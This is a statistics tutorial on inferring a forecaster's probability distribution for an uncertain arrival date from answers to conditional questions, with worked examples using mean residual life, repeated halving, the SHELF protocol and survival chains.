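# Inferring a Forecaster's Probability Distribution from Answers to Conditional Questions

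## What conditional questions are and what they can reveal

A conditional question asks someone to suppose that something is true and then make a judgement, for example "If the tunnel has not opened by 2040, when would you expect it to open?" Statisticians, decision analysts and survey researchers use such questions in elicitation, the process of expressing a person's beliefs as probabilities. A full description of someone's beliefs about an uncertain date is a curve that gives a probability for every stretch of the future. Over years of interviewing experts for decision analyses, Staël von Holstein and Matheson (*A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, 1978) found that their subjects could seldom express their uncertainty as a curve, or as the averages and spreads that summarise one.

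A forecaster at the start of 2030 may follow a new technology closely but have no idea how to draw a probability curve for its arrival date. She can still answer three smaller questions. Asked for the chance that it will not have arrived by the start of 2040, she says 40%. Asked what date she would expect on average if it does arrive by then, she says the start of 2035, and if it does not, the start of 2055. We can use these answers to calculate her average date over all cases, which she never stated. They also show roughly how her probability is spread, with 60% in the first decade and the rest falling on average 15 years after that decade ends. Further questions of the same sort fill in more of the curve.

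### The terms, on a small example

Suppose her answers came from the beliefs in the table below. These are very coarse, with only five possible dates, each the start of a year, and we assume for now that she is certain the technology will come eventually.

| Arrival | Wait from 2030 | Probability | Chance it has arrived by then | Chance it has not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 2 years | 10% | 10% | 90% |
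| 2034 | 4 years | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 2038 | 8 years | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 2045 | 15 years | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2065 | 35 years | 20% | 100% | 0% |

The probability distribution consists of the possible dates and their probabilities. If T is the wait in years, the cumulative probability F(t) is the chance that T is at most t, and the survival function S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the chance that the event has not happened within t years. Here S(10), the chance that it has not happened by the start of 2040, is 40%.

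The mean is the probability-weighted average, 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.2 × 35 = 13 years, or the start of 2043. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability first reaches 50%, which is 2038. The mode is the most likely date, 2034. Quantiles generalise the median to other percentages. For example, the 90% quantile is the date at which the cumulative probability first reaches 90%, which is 2065.

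This forecaster could defensibly answer 2034, 2038 or 2043 when asked for "the expected date". These answers differ because the distribution is skewed, with a long tail of late dates. If the last 20% of the probability moved from 2065 to 2095, the mean would increase by six years, while the median and the mode would stay the same.

### Two laws for putting the answers together

The law of total probability lets a person reach the chance of an event by way of separate cases. She takes the chance of the event within each case, weights it by the chance of the case, and adds. The cases must not overlap and must cover every possibility. With a vertical bar for "given" and B₁ to Bₙ for the cases:

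P(A) = P(A | B₁) P(B₁) + … + P(A | Bₙ) P(Bₙ)

Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives an example from forecasting practice. An expert offhandedly gives a statement a 10% probability. She then estimates how likely a related statement is, and how likely the original would be if the related one were true and if it were false. These answers imply a probability of 13% for the original statement. (For example, invented answers of 25%, 40% and 4% give 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.13.) Her first estimate is therefore inconsistent with her later answers, though the law of total probability doesn't determine whether 10% or 13% is closer to the truth. Molly takes the shift as a sign that the related statement was worth thinking about.

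The law of total expectation does the same for averages:

E[T] = E[T | B₁] P(B₁) + … + E[T | Bₙ] P(Bₙ)

Each E[T | B] is a conditional mean, the average of T over only those cases in which B holds. In the forecaster's three answers, arrival by 2040 has a 60% chance and an average wait of 5 years, so later arrival has a 40% chance, with an average wait of 25 years. The overall mean is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 13 years, the same as in the table. The equation can also be solved for the probability, so a forecaster who dislikes giving probabilities can imply one by naming the overall average date and the two conditional ones.

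But her three answers are too few to determine the whole curve, so the shape of any curve drawn through them depends partly on the choices of the person drawing it. Someone who put 60% on exactly 2035 and 40% on exactly 2055 would give the same three answers and have the same mean, but a median of 2035 instead of 2038.

### When the event may never come

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often say they "have a two-year timeline". Most of them probably mean the median of their distribution, which forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold also tend to use. They usually cannot mean the plain mean, because it does not exist as a date if the forecaster gives any probability to the event never happening. The mean is infinite if "never" counts as an infinite wait, and undefined if an event that never happens has no date. A "mean date" therefore has to be a mean conditional on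 the event happening.

If the forecaster gives a modest probability to "never", her median is still a date, but a later one. Suppose she gives 20% to "never" and spreads the other 80% over her five dates in the old proportions. Her mean date conditional on arrival is still 2043, but the cumulative probability at 2038 falls from 60% to 48%, so her median moves to 2045. Once the probability of "never" exceeds one half, the median is not a date either.

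The possibility that the technology never arrives also affects questions that do not mention it. Her chance that it has not arrived by 2040 is now 52%, and "never" accounts for 20 of those 52 points. So when somebody asks, "If it has not happened by 2040, when would you expect it?", she gives a 38% chance, under that condition, to its never happening. The question should add "supposing that it comes at all." Her two conditional dates both assume arrival, so they should be weighted by her chances given arrival, which are still 60% and 40%. Weights of 48% and 52% do not assume arrival, and using them gives an incorrect mean in 2045.

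A survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked separately whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI here means roughly AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if this happens, a median year of 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and would not reach even odds until a later year.

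### Conditions on the date, on the world and on arrival

The condition "not by 2040" concerns only the date itself, so the forecaster removes the part of her distribution before 2040 and scales up the rest. Since P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), her probability of no arrival by 2050, given none by 2040, is S(20)/S(10) = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 (in the original table, without "never"). All such answers come from the same curve, so they constrain one another, and an interviewer can catch contradictions between them.

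A scenario is a supposition about the world other than the date of the event. Staël von Holstein and Matheson describe somebody who is stuck forecasting the sales of a new product because the main competitor might launch a similar one. They advise making two separate forecasts, one for each case. The two can differ by any amount without contradiction, and combining them into a single forecast of sales requires the probability that the competitor launches. Eliciting and averaging forecasts in this way is called the extension method. Sometimes the forecasts are never averaged. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a British project on the demand for health services in 2035, in which experts gave their distributions for long-term illness under "business as now". Those distributions leave out the chance that business changes. The experts received a questionnaire about alternative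 scenarios a few days later.

The condition of arrival is "supposing that it comes at all." Formally, this is another condition on the date, that T is finite, but it is worth naming separately because speakers often leave it unsaid.

Conditions on the date are easily confused with conditions on the scenario, because a date that passes without the event is evidence about which scenario holds. Suppose the forecaster gives even odds to heavy public funding, and puts the probability of arrival by 2040 at 80% with it and 40% without it. That averages to her 60%. If 2040 passes with no arrival, heavy funding accounts for only 10 of the remaining 40 percentage points, so its probability drops from 50% to 25%. If she answers "when, if not by 2040?" while still picturing the well-funded world of her first guess, her date will probably be too early.

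### From probability encoding to present protocols

The idea that probability is a personal degree of belief goes back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Since the early 1950s, psychologists, and later economists and statisticians, have studied how to ask people about such beliefs, mostly in laboratories.

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is an early example of asking experts when breakthroughs would arrive. It describes six expert panels run at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, using the Delphi technique, in which experts answer successive questionnaires without meeting and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. One panel received 49 possible breakthroughs and gave the probability that each would be realised in each of several time intervals. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out each expert's 50% year, the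 year by which the expert thought the breakthrough as likely as not to have happened. In the next round they asked directly for the 50% and 90% years of the items still in dispute, and allowed the answer "never". For drugs to control personality, the panel's median 50% year was 2050 when derived from the intervals and 2000 when asked for directly. The wording and the make-up of the panel had also changed between rounds, so the form of the question may not explain this large difference, and Gordon and Helmer only conjectured about the cause.

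Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, also trace the statistical branch of the subject to the 1960s. This branch uses the elicited distribution as a prior, which is later updated with data. In the 1970s the Stanford Research Institute turned elicitation into a consulting practice. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, described its methods and called them "probability encoding", a term that Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, still list as a synonym for prior elicitation. One of the institute's techniques implicitly asked conditional questions. The interviewer moves a dividing point until the subject is equally willing to bet on either side, which gives the median, and then divides each half in the same way. Dividing the upper half amounts to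 asking for the subject's median given that the value is above the first median.

According to O'Hagan, the leading protocols are now the three that the European Food Safety Authority recommended in 2014. They differ mainly in how they combine the judgements of several experts. Cooke's protocol weights the experts by their performance on test questions to which the organiser knows the answers. SHELF, the Sheffield framework, has them judge privately, then discuss, then agree on what an impartial observer would believe. A probabilistic version of Delphi keeps them anonymous. Some fields have their own versions, such as the one for medicine in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and Claxton, 2021). For a single expert, the task has hardly changed. Jeremy Oakley, one of SHELF's two developers, describes it in *Expert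 elicitation* as constructing a full distribution from a small number of simple judgements. Few people who build statistical models do this. Mikkola and colleagues blame a lack of general methods, convenient software and convincing success stories, though they present this as their own assessment rather than a finding.

### Why an easy question can still get a bad answer

A question is easier to answer when it asks for one number, under a concrete supposition, about something for which the person has familiar evidence. The Stanford manual gives similar rules. It says the subject should choose the unit, because somebody who thinks in barrels will waste effort converting to gallons. The questions should separate cases that she would otherwise have to combine in her head. The quantity should be defined so that a clairvoyant could give its value without asking what was meant. "The price of wheat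 in 1980" is too vague, but the closing price of 10,000 bushels in Chicago on 30 June 1980 is specific enough. Suppositions should meet the same standard, which "if progress stalls" does not.

A conditional question that is easy to answer can still get an inaccurate answer. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that people judge an event likely when they can tell a coherent story that leads to it, even if the story needs several unlikely steps, and a concrete supposition encourages such stories. People also make assumptions that they never mention, such as no war and no price controls, so their answer to a question with one stated condition may depend on several others. O'Hagan considers judgements about one quantity given the value of another appreciably harder than judgements about a single quantity, and he knows of essentially no research on which of these judgements people make reliably.

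Even the forecaster's two average dates may be unreliable. The Stanford interviewers found that people readily gave the mean and spread of a distribution when asked, but usually did not understand what those numbers implied. Whether people who are asked for a mean actually report one is an empirical question.

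## Asking for the average date before and after a cut-off

To see how three average dates yield a probability, suppose that the forecaster has thought further about the technology and now expects it, if it comes at all, in 2045 on average (dates still mean the start of the year). If it comes by 2040, she would expect it in 2034 on average, and if it comes later, in 2060. Let p be her probability that it comes after 2040. By the law of total expectation,

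2045 = (1 − p) × 2034 + p × 2060

and therefore

p = (2045 − 2034) / (2060 − 2034) = 11/26 = 0.42.

In general, p = (μ − a) / (b − a), where μ is the overall mean, a is the mean given arrival before the cut-off and b is the mean given arrival after it. The overall mean lies a fraction p of the way from a to b. Here, 2045 is 42% of the way from 2034 to 2060.

Like the dates, the 42% is conditional on arrival. If she also gives a 10% chance to "never", her probability that it has not arrived by 2040 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 48%.

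### How far a small error carries

If she had said 2048 instead of 2045, the formula would give 14/26 = 0.54, making arrival after 2040 more likely than not instead of less. She may have picked the date with little thought, but each year added to the overall mean raises p by 1/26, or almost 4 percentage points. If she rounds to the nearest five years, her "2045" could mean anything from mid-2042 to mid-2047, and p could be anything from 33% to 52%.

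Errors in the conditional means matter somewhat less. Moving the early mean one year later lowers p by about 2.2 points, and moving the late mean one year later lowers it by about 1.6. If all three of her answers are too late by the same number of years, the errors cancel. If the overall mean and a conditional mean are off in opposite directions, the errors add up. For example, answers of 2048 overall and 2057 for late arrival give 61%, while 2042 and 2063 give 28%.

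Answering with the wrong kind of average causes a larger error. The five-date table used earlier has an overall mean of 2043 and conditional means of 2035 and 2055, which correctly give a probability of 8/20 = 40% for arrival after 2040. If someone with those beliefs gave her median, 2038, as the overall date but gave true means for the other two, she would appear to put that probability at only 3/20 = 15%.

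The same equation is much less sensitive to errors when it is used to calculate the overall mean from p and the two conditional means. An error of 5 percentage points in p then moves the overall mean by only 1.3 years. So if she is willing to give a probability, it is better to ask for it, calculate the overall mean, and use her own overall mean as a check.

### What two remaining waits determine

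Her answer of 2060 also means that, if the technology has not arrived by 2040, she expects to wait another 20 years. This further wait is the mean remaining time m(t), where t is the number of years after 2030. So m(10) = 20, and her overall mean wait is m(0) = 15.

For a human lifetime, m(t) is the life expectancy at age t. *Boundary-free Estimators of the Mean Residual Life Function by Transformation* (2020) gives "mean excess loss" as another name for it. Guess and Proschan (1985), in *Mean Residual Life*, trace its use back to the third century and recommend it partly because a mean is easy to explain to someone without statistical training. But they have in mind averages calculated from recorded lifetimes of machines, patients and animals, while a forecaster has no such record and must produce the average from her own beliefs.

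Suppose she gives only m(0) = 15 and m(10) = 20, and says nothing about when an early arrival would come. Her mean wait given arrival by 2040 must still be somewhere between 0 and 10 years. Call it a. The three-means formula, in years from 2030, becomes

S(10) = (15 − a) / (30 − a)

If every early arrival came almost at once, a would be close to 0 and S(10) close to 0.5. If every early arrival came just at the start of 2040, a would be 10 and S(10) would be 0.25. Her two answers therefore put the chance of no arrival by 2040 between 25% and 50%, and cannot narrow it further. Inequalities that Guess and Proschan list rearrange to the same limits for any t, with μ = m(0):

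(μ − t) / m(t) ≤ S(t) ≤ μ / (t + m(t))

If she also says that m(20) = 25, the chance of no arrival by 2050, given none by 2040, must be between (20 − 10)/25 = 40% and 20/(10 + 25) = 57%. Multiplying these limits by those for the first decade puts S(20) between 10% and 29%.

Asking about more dates in the first decade narrows the range for 2040. The table assumes that her extra answers rise steadily from 15 to 20, so she would answer 17.5 for 2035.

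| Years for which she gives a remaining wait | Possible chance of no arrival by 2040 |
|---|---|
| 2030 and 2040 | 25% to 50% |
| 2030, 2035 and 2040 | 36% to 47% |
| Every year from 2030 to 2040 | 41% to 43% |

A single extra answer removes more than half of the range. With an answer for every instant, only one value would remain.

### Recovering the whole distribution

That value comes from a formula that turns the mean remaining times into a survival function:

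S(t) = [m(0) / m(t)] × exp(−∫₀ᵗ du / m(u))

To derive it, start from the chance that she is still waiting at some later time u, given that she is still waiting at t. This is S(u)/S(t). Adding up these chances over all future times gives her expected further wait, so

m(t) = A(t) / S(t), where A(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du

and A(t) is the area under the survival curve to the right of t. Gupta and Bradley (2008), in *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate*, obtain this from the definition of m(t) by exchanging the order of two integrals. As t advances, the area shrinks at a rate equal to the height of the curve, so A′(t) = −S(t). Dividing both sides by A(t) gives

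A′(t) / A(t) = −1 / m(t)

The left side is the derivative of log A(t), so integrating from 0 to t gives A(t) = A(0) exp(−∫₀ᵗ du / m(u)). Since S(0) = 1, A(0) is m(0), and dividing A(t) by m(t) gives the formula.

Two different distributions therefore cannot have the same mean remaining time, m(t), at every date t. According to Guess and Proschan, David Cox set the proof as an exercise in a 1962 textbook. Lillo (2000), in *Note on Characterization Problem of Nagaraja and Nevzorov*, gives the exact conditions under which a function gives the conditional means of some distribution. For an interviewer, the main condition is that the expected date, t + m(t), must never move earlier as t increases.

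Now take her three answers, 15, 20 and 25 years given no arrival after 0, 10 and 20 years. They lie on the straight line m(t) = 15 + 0.5t. The integral of 1/m(u) from 0 to t is 2 ln[(15 + 0.5t)/15], so the exponential factor is [15/(15 + 0.5t)]². Multiplying by m(0)/m(t) supplies a third factor of the same kind:

S(t) = [15 / (15 + 0.5t)]³

This gives S(10) = 0.75³ = 0.42, which matches the three-means calculation. The curve also implies a mean of 2034 for arrivals by 2040, the date she gave. Her median wait, where S(t) = 0.5, is about 7.8 years, so she gives even odds of arrival before late 2037 even though her mean date is 2045.

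Suppose a second forecaster has the same mean wait but says "another 15 years" no matter how long the wait has already lasted. Then m(t) is always 15, the factor m(0)/m(t) is always 1, and S(t) = exp(−t/15). This is the exponential distribution, the only one with a constant mean remaining time. His chance of no arrival by 2040 is 51%, and his median wait is 10.4 years. A third forecaster thinks arrival is equally likely at any time in the next 30 years, so his mean remaining wait shrinks by half a year for each year that passes without an arrival.

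| | Wait shrinks: 15, 10, 5 | Wait stays at 15 | Wait grows: 15, 20, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival by 2040 | 67% | 51% | 42% |
| No arrival by 2050 | 33% | 26% | 22% |
| No arrival by 2090 | 0% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Median wait | 15 years | 10.4 years | 7.8 years |

All three forecasters expect the technology in 2045 on average. The one whose expected wait grows puts more probability than the other two on both early and very late dates. Her long expected wait after 2040 pulls her overall mean later, so she must put more probability on early arrival to keep that mean at 2045. This may be surprising, since "if it hasn't come by 2040 I'd expect another 20 years" sounds pessimistic.

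The rate of arrival also shows this. Let r(t) be the chance of arrival per year at time t, given no arrival before then. Gupta and Bradley give the relation m′(t) = r(t)m(t) − 1, which rearranges to r(t) = [1 + m′(t)] / m(t). For the growing wait, the rate starts at 1.5/15 = 10% a year and falls to 7.5% by 2040. For the constant wait, it is always 1/15, or 6.7%.

### How much depends on the line between the answers

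She gave only three numbers. An analyst chose the straight line through them, and any other family of curves would also be an analyst's choice. The formula for the chance of no arrival by 2040 uses only the values of m(t) from 2030 to 2040. An analyst who won't assume a straight line might still assume that the remaining wait never shrinks during that decade. The wait then stays between 15 and 20 years, so the integral lies between 10/20 and 10/15, and S(10) must be between 0.75 × exp(−0.67) = 39% and 0.75 × exp(−0.5) = 45%. Without that assumption the range was 25% to 50%, so most of the precision comes from a mild assumption about the direction of change in her wait, which she could confirm or deny.

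Errors in the answers themselves are harder to handle. If she gives 18 years instead of 15 for her overall wait and keeps 20 for the wait after 2040, a straight line between them gives S(10) = 0.9⁶ = 53%. That jump is almost the same as in the three-means formula because both calculations compare two averages that are only a few years apart.

### Why the wait can lengthen

A forecaster can coherently expect a longer remaining wait after ten years without an arrival than they expected at the start, if those ten years suggest that the problem is harder than they thought.

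Suppose someone thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The mean remaining time is always 5 years if it is easy and always 25 if it is hard, so at the start her overall mean is 15 years. If the problem is still unsolved after ten years, the chance that it is hard has risen from 50% to 83%, because most easy problems would have been solved by then. Her mean remaining time is now 0.83 × 25 + 0.17 × 5 = 21.6 years. After 20 years it is 24.2. Her answers of 15, 21.6 and 24.2 are close to the forecaster's 15, 20 and 25, even though the mean remaining time within each case never changes.

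Her exact straight line can also be interpreted this way. Suppose the yearly rate of arrival is constant but unknown, so that her beliefs are a mixture of exponential distributions. Guess and Proschan report Morrison's result that the mean remaining time of such a mixture rises in a straight line if and only if the uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution over positive numbers). Her gamma distribution has a mean of 10% a year and a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

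Growing waits also occur in data. Guess and Proschan mention newborn children, whose remaining life expectancy rises once they have survived the dangerous first period, and employees, since someone who has been with a company for four years is likely to stay longer from then on than someone who joined two months ago. Social scientists have modeled the lengths of wars and strikes using distributions in which the expected remaining time grows. Guess and Proschan also analyze an experiment in which 72 guinea pigs received tuberculosis bacteria. The animals lived 142 days on average. Those still alive after 79 days lived another 79 on average, but those alive after 249 days lived another 208, presumably because the survivors were the more resistant animals.

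A growing wait is reasonable in these examples, but not in every forecast. If a project has a fixed schedule, or a part wears out with use, the remaining wait should shrink. When a forecaster's answers imply a growing wait, the interviewer can ask what she would learn from ten years without arrival. If she cannot name anything, a constant or shrinking wait may describe her beliefs better.

### When there is no average to ask for

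The formula requires a finite mean, which a forecaster's distribution may not have even if she is certain that the technology will arrive. The straight line above belongs to the Pareto family, which Hall and Wellner use as an example in *Estimation of Mean Residual Life*. In this family, the mean remaining wait grows faster when the tail of late dates is heavier. If the tail is heavy enough, the mean wait is infinite at every date, even though S(t) still falls to zero, and the forecaster has no correct answer to "how much longer, on average?"

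Even a finite mean can depend heavily on a small chance of a very late arrival. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to arrival a thousand years from now, that alone contributes 10 years to her mean wait. She may have no settled opinion about whether the 1% belongs at a thousand years, at three hundred or under "never", yet her choice changes the mean by years. Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Shaked (2010), in *The Decreasing Percentile Residual Life Aging Notion*, warn of the same problem in data, where a single long survivor can change the mean remaining time considerably. In the guinea pig experiment, the mean of 208 days is taken over six animals and would be 180 days without the longest-lived one.

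As with the three means, the S(t) that the formula returns is conditional on arrival, and any chance of "never" enters afterwards.

### Averages before a cut-off

An interviewer can avoid the far future by asking only about dates before a cut-off: "Supposing it comes by 2040, when would you expect it on average?" This average always exists, since it cannot be later than 2040, and "never" drops out of the question. Lillo proves that these means also determine a distribution when she gives them for every cut-off. Let d(t) be the mean wait given arrival within t years, and let b be the latest cut-off. The chance of arrival within t years, given arrival within b, is

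F(t) = [(b − d(b)) / (t − d(t))] × exp(−∫ₜᵇ du / (u − d(u)))

The proof resembles the earlier one, but uses the area under F to the left of t instead of the area under S to the right of t.

For example, suppose that for every cut-off up to 2100 she puts the average arrival date a third of the way from 2030 to the cut-off. Then d(t) = t/3 and b = 70, and the formula simplifies to F(t) = √(t/70). Half of her probability for this century falls within the first 17.5 years, before mid-2047. To get unconditional probabilities, she needs to give only one more number, her probability of arrival by 2100. If it is 80%, her probability of arrival by mid-2047 is 40%.

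This avoids the infinite mean, but it doesn't show how the remaining 20% divides between later dates and "never". For many purposes that is acceptable, because those are the dates she has least to say about.

### Averages between two cut-offs

The interviewer can also ask for the average date supposing arrival falls within a window, such as 2040 to 2050. The three-means formula then works inside any stretch of time. On the forecaster's curve with growing waits, the mean is 2034 for arrival by 2040, 2044 for arrival between 2040 and 2050, and 2037 for arrival by 2050, all rounded to whole years. So, given arrival by 2050, the chance of arrival between 2040 and 2050 is (2037 − 2034)/(2044 − 2034) = 30%.

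The true figure on that curve is 26%, and rounding accounts for the difference. The two conditional means are now 10 years apart instead of 26, so each year of error in the mean for the two decades combined moves the result by 10 percentage points. Narrower windows give more detail about the shape of the curve but make the results more sensitive to error.

Ruiz and Navarro (1996), in *Characterizations Based on Conditional Expectations of the Doubled Truncated Distribution*, proved the general theorem that knowing the mean between x and y for every pair of cut-offs is enough to determine a continuous distribution. They also gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a function of two cut-offs to give the means of such a distribution.

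To see how the means contain this information, consider moving one end of a window slightly. The mean shifts by an amount that depends on how much probability lies at that end. Sankaran and Sunoj (2004), in *Identification of models using failure rate and mean residual life*, write this as a pair of equations. With M for the mean of the window from x to y, and f for the probability density (the probability per year at a given date):

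∂M/∂x = (M − x) × f(x) / [F(y) − F(x)]

∂M/∂y = (y − M) × f(y) / [F(y) − F(x)]

For the window from 2040 to 2050 on the same curve, moving the start one year later shifts the mean by about eight months, and moving the end one year later shifts it by about four. Dividing each shift by the distance between the mean and the end that moved gives two numbers whose ratio is the ratio of the densities, so the density at 2040 is about 2.4 times that at 2050. Repeating this for other pairs of dates gives the relative height of the curve everywhere, and its scale is fixed because the probabilities must add up to 1.

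We can't expect forecasters to tell a four-month shift in an imagined average from an eight-month one. The theorem guarantees that exact answers contain the information, but an interviewer would do better to use a few wide windows and the three-means formula.

### Why medians at every date are not enough

Means depend heavily on remote dates, so an alternative is to ask for medians: "If it has not come by 2040, by what year would you give even odds?" A median exists even when the mean is infinite. Unlike the mean remaining time, however, the median remaining time does not identify a distribution, even if it is known at every date.

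Suppose a forecaster always answers "another ten years". Her survival function must then halve over every ten-year period, whatever its starting point:

S(t + 10) = ½ S(t) for every t

The exponential curve S(t) = 2^(−t/10) satisfies this condition. So does any other curve that falls from 1 to ½ over the first decade, as long as each later decade repeats the previous one at half the height. The condition relates only dates that are a whole number of decades apart, so it doesn't constrain how the probability is spread within a decade.

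Franco-Pereira and colleagues, following work by Gupta and Langford from 1984, add a ripple to a smooth survival curve to construct two distributions that share a given percentile of remaining time at every date. The same method works here if we multiply the exponential curve by 1 + 0.09 sin(2πt/10), a wave that repeats every ten years and is small enough that the curve never rises. The smooth and rippled curves both have a median remaining time of exactly ten years at every date, but they give different probabilities of arrival. The chance of no arrival by mid-2032 is 84% on the smooth curve and 92% on the rippled one, and by mid-2037 it is 59% on the smooth curve and 54% on the rippled one.

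Mean remaining times would distinguish the two curves, because each mean depends on the whole curve after its date, while the median depends on only one point of it. The mean is always 14.4 years on the smooth curve, but on the rippled one it is 13.3 years in mid-2032 and 15.8 years in mid-2037. Few people would hold beliefs that ripple every ten years, so an analyst who assumes a smooth curve loses little by using medians. But the analyst is then assuming the smoothness, since the forecaster's answers do not imply it.

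The forecaster can also supply the missing information directly. *On the median residual lifetime and its aging properties* (2005) establishes that the median remaining times determine the distribution once the survival function is also known over a suitable interval. For a forecaster who always says "another ten years", that interval is the first decade. If she gives the chance of no arrival by each date from 2030 to 2040, we can calculate every later chance by halving the one ten years earlier.

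## Asking for midpoints and for the chance of passing each date

Three or four medians give a usable outline of a distribution, so the interviewer doesn't need one at every date. In repeated halving, the forecaster gives the median of her distribution, then the median of each half, and continues as long as she can judge whether two pieces are equally likely. In a survival chain, the interviewer picks the dates, and the forecaster gives the chance of passing each one without an arrival, given none by the previous date. Neither procedure uses a conditional mean, so a tiny chance of arrival in a thousand years hardly affects the answers.

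### Repeated halving

Three questions divide the distribution into quarters:

1. "Supposing that the technology comes at all, which date is it equally likely to come before or after?"
2. "Suppose you find out that it comes before that date, but not when. Which date is it now equally likely to come before or after?"
3. "Suppose instead that it comes after your first date. Which date is it now equally likely to come before or after?"

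If the forecaster's beliefs follow the curve with growing waits, S(t) = [15/(15 + 0.5t)]³, her answers are about 2038, 2033 and 2048. She puts a quarter of her probability on each of the periods before 2033, from 2033 to 2038, from 2038 to 2048, and after 2048. Halving the late end twice more would give 2060 and 2076, with 12.5% of her probability after 2060 and 6.25% after 2076.

She never has to state a probability. O'Hagan notes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that these questions only require an expert to find equally likely ranges, but that people new to the idea find it hard and need training.

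An error in the first answer carries over into the others, because they split the two ranges it created. Suppose she says 2040 instead of 2038 and then answers the other two questions perfectly. On her own curve, 58% of the probability lies before 2040, so her next two answers mark the 29% and 79% points, but the analyst records them as 25% and 75%. In general, if the first answer is really at probability q, the next two are at q/2 and (1 + q)/2. The error in probability halves at each step, from 8 points to 4 and then to 2. The error in years can still grow, because the probability is spread more thinly over late dates. Her median is 2.2 years too late, her upper quartile 2.8 years too late, and the date with a 12.5% chance remaining after it 3.5 years too late. Her lower quartile is off by only about seven months.

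Asking her whether arrival is as likely between the two quartiles as outside them will not reveal this error. The probability between them is (1 + q)/2 − q/2, which is one half whatever q is, so she will agree even if her median is badly wrong. It is better to ask her to compare the stretch from the first quartile to the median with the stretch from the median to the third quartile. With the mistaken answers, the stretch just before 2040 holds 29% of her probability and the stretch just after it holds 21%. If she would rather bet on the earlier stretch, the median has to move earlier, and she should then redo the two quartiles.

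### The order of questions in the Sheffield protocol

The Sheffield protocol, SHELF, does not start with the median. Its developers designed it for groups, but SHELF needs only trivial changes for a single expert, and its sequence for one uncertain quantity is short:

1. A plausible range: a lower and an upper bound such that the expert would be very surprised to find the true value outside them.
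2. The median.
3. The quartiles, or else the tertiles, which divide the possible values into three equally likely parts.

The facilitator asks for the range first because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give intervals that are too narrow. The facilitator then asks the expert to imagine somebody reporting that the true value is just outside the range. If the expert would think the report must be mistaken, the bounds can stay; otherwise, they should move outwards. When the expert then gives a median, the only anchors are the expert's own bounds, one on each side, and O'Hagan expects their effects to roughly cancel out.

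The protocol deliberately attaches no percentage to the range. To show why, O'Hagan asked people on one of his courses about a taxi journey to Heathrow airport that normally takes 33 minutes. He had some start with a time they were 95% sure the journey would not exceed, and others with a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups gave about 90 minutes on average. This was a single small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% bound give a number that feels safe. SHELF therefore fits a distribution to the median and the quartiles or tertiles, and uses the bounds only to set limits for families of curves that need them.

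For an arrival date, the upper bound is particularly vague. On the forecaster's curve, the chance of a later arrival is 5% in 2081 and doesn't fall to 1% until 2139, and she could reasonably call either date her upper bound. Her lower bound is practically 2030. Because the lower bound is eight years from her median and the upper bound is 40 to 100 years from it, we have less reason to expect the two pulls to cancel than we would for a quantity with a roughly symmetrical distribution.

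Facilitators choose between quartiles and tertiles largely by preference. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021) describes the practice at the drug company Novartis, which favours tertiles because its staff think three equal parts are easier to consider than four. The expert can also find tertiles without using the median, so a wrong median is more likely to conflict with them. The forecaster's tertiles are about 2034 and 2043. The upper quartile is later than the upper tertile, but a quarter of the probability still lies beyond it.

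### The survival chain

A survival chain begins with dates instead of probabilities. For the 2030 forecaster, the questions might be:

1. "What is the chance that the technology has not arrived by 2040?"
2. "Suppose it has not arrived by 2040. What is the chance that it has still not arrived by 2050?"
3. "Suppose it has not arrived by 2050. What is the chance that it has still not arrived by 2060?"

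On the same curve she answers 0.42, 0.51 and 0.58. The chance of passing several dates is the product of the chances of passing each in turn:

S(30) = S(10) × [S(20)/S(10)] × [S(30)/S(20)] = 0.42 × 0.51 × 0.58 = 0.12

The table also gives the results if all three of her answers are 0.05 too high, and if all three are 0.05 too low.

| Period | Chance of no arrival in it, given none before | No arrival by its end | Each answer 0.05 too high | Each answer 0.05 too low |
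|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2040 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 2050 to 2060 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The error grows along the chain as a proportion of the answer, though not in percentage points. In the fourth column, the figure for 2040 is 12% too high, the one for 2050 is 23% too high, and the one for 2060 is a third too high. The error for 2060 would matter to somebody deciding how much to spend on preparing for a world still without the technology in that year.

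Unrelated errors would partly cancel. If each link had a typical error of 0.05 in a random direction, the typical error for 2060 would be about 2 percentage points instead of 3 or 4. But a forecaster who is too optimistic about the first decade is probably too optimistic about the next two for the same reasons, so an interviewer shouldn't count on errors canceling.

Shorter periods make the problem worse. Going from 2030 to 2060 year by year takes 30 links, averaging 0.933. If each is 0.01 too high, the product is 0.17, and if each is 0.01 too low, it is 0.09. Few people can tell a 93% chance from a 94% chance, but an error of one point a year changes the product as much as an error of five points a decade.

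### From links to a yearly rate

The yearly rate of arrival r(t) from the earlier formulas is what statisticians call the hazard rate. The survival function follows from it:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ r(u) du)

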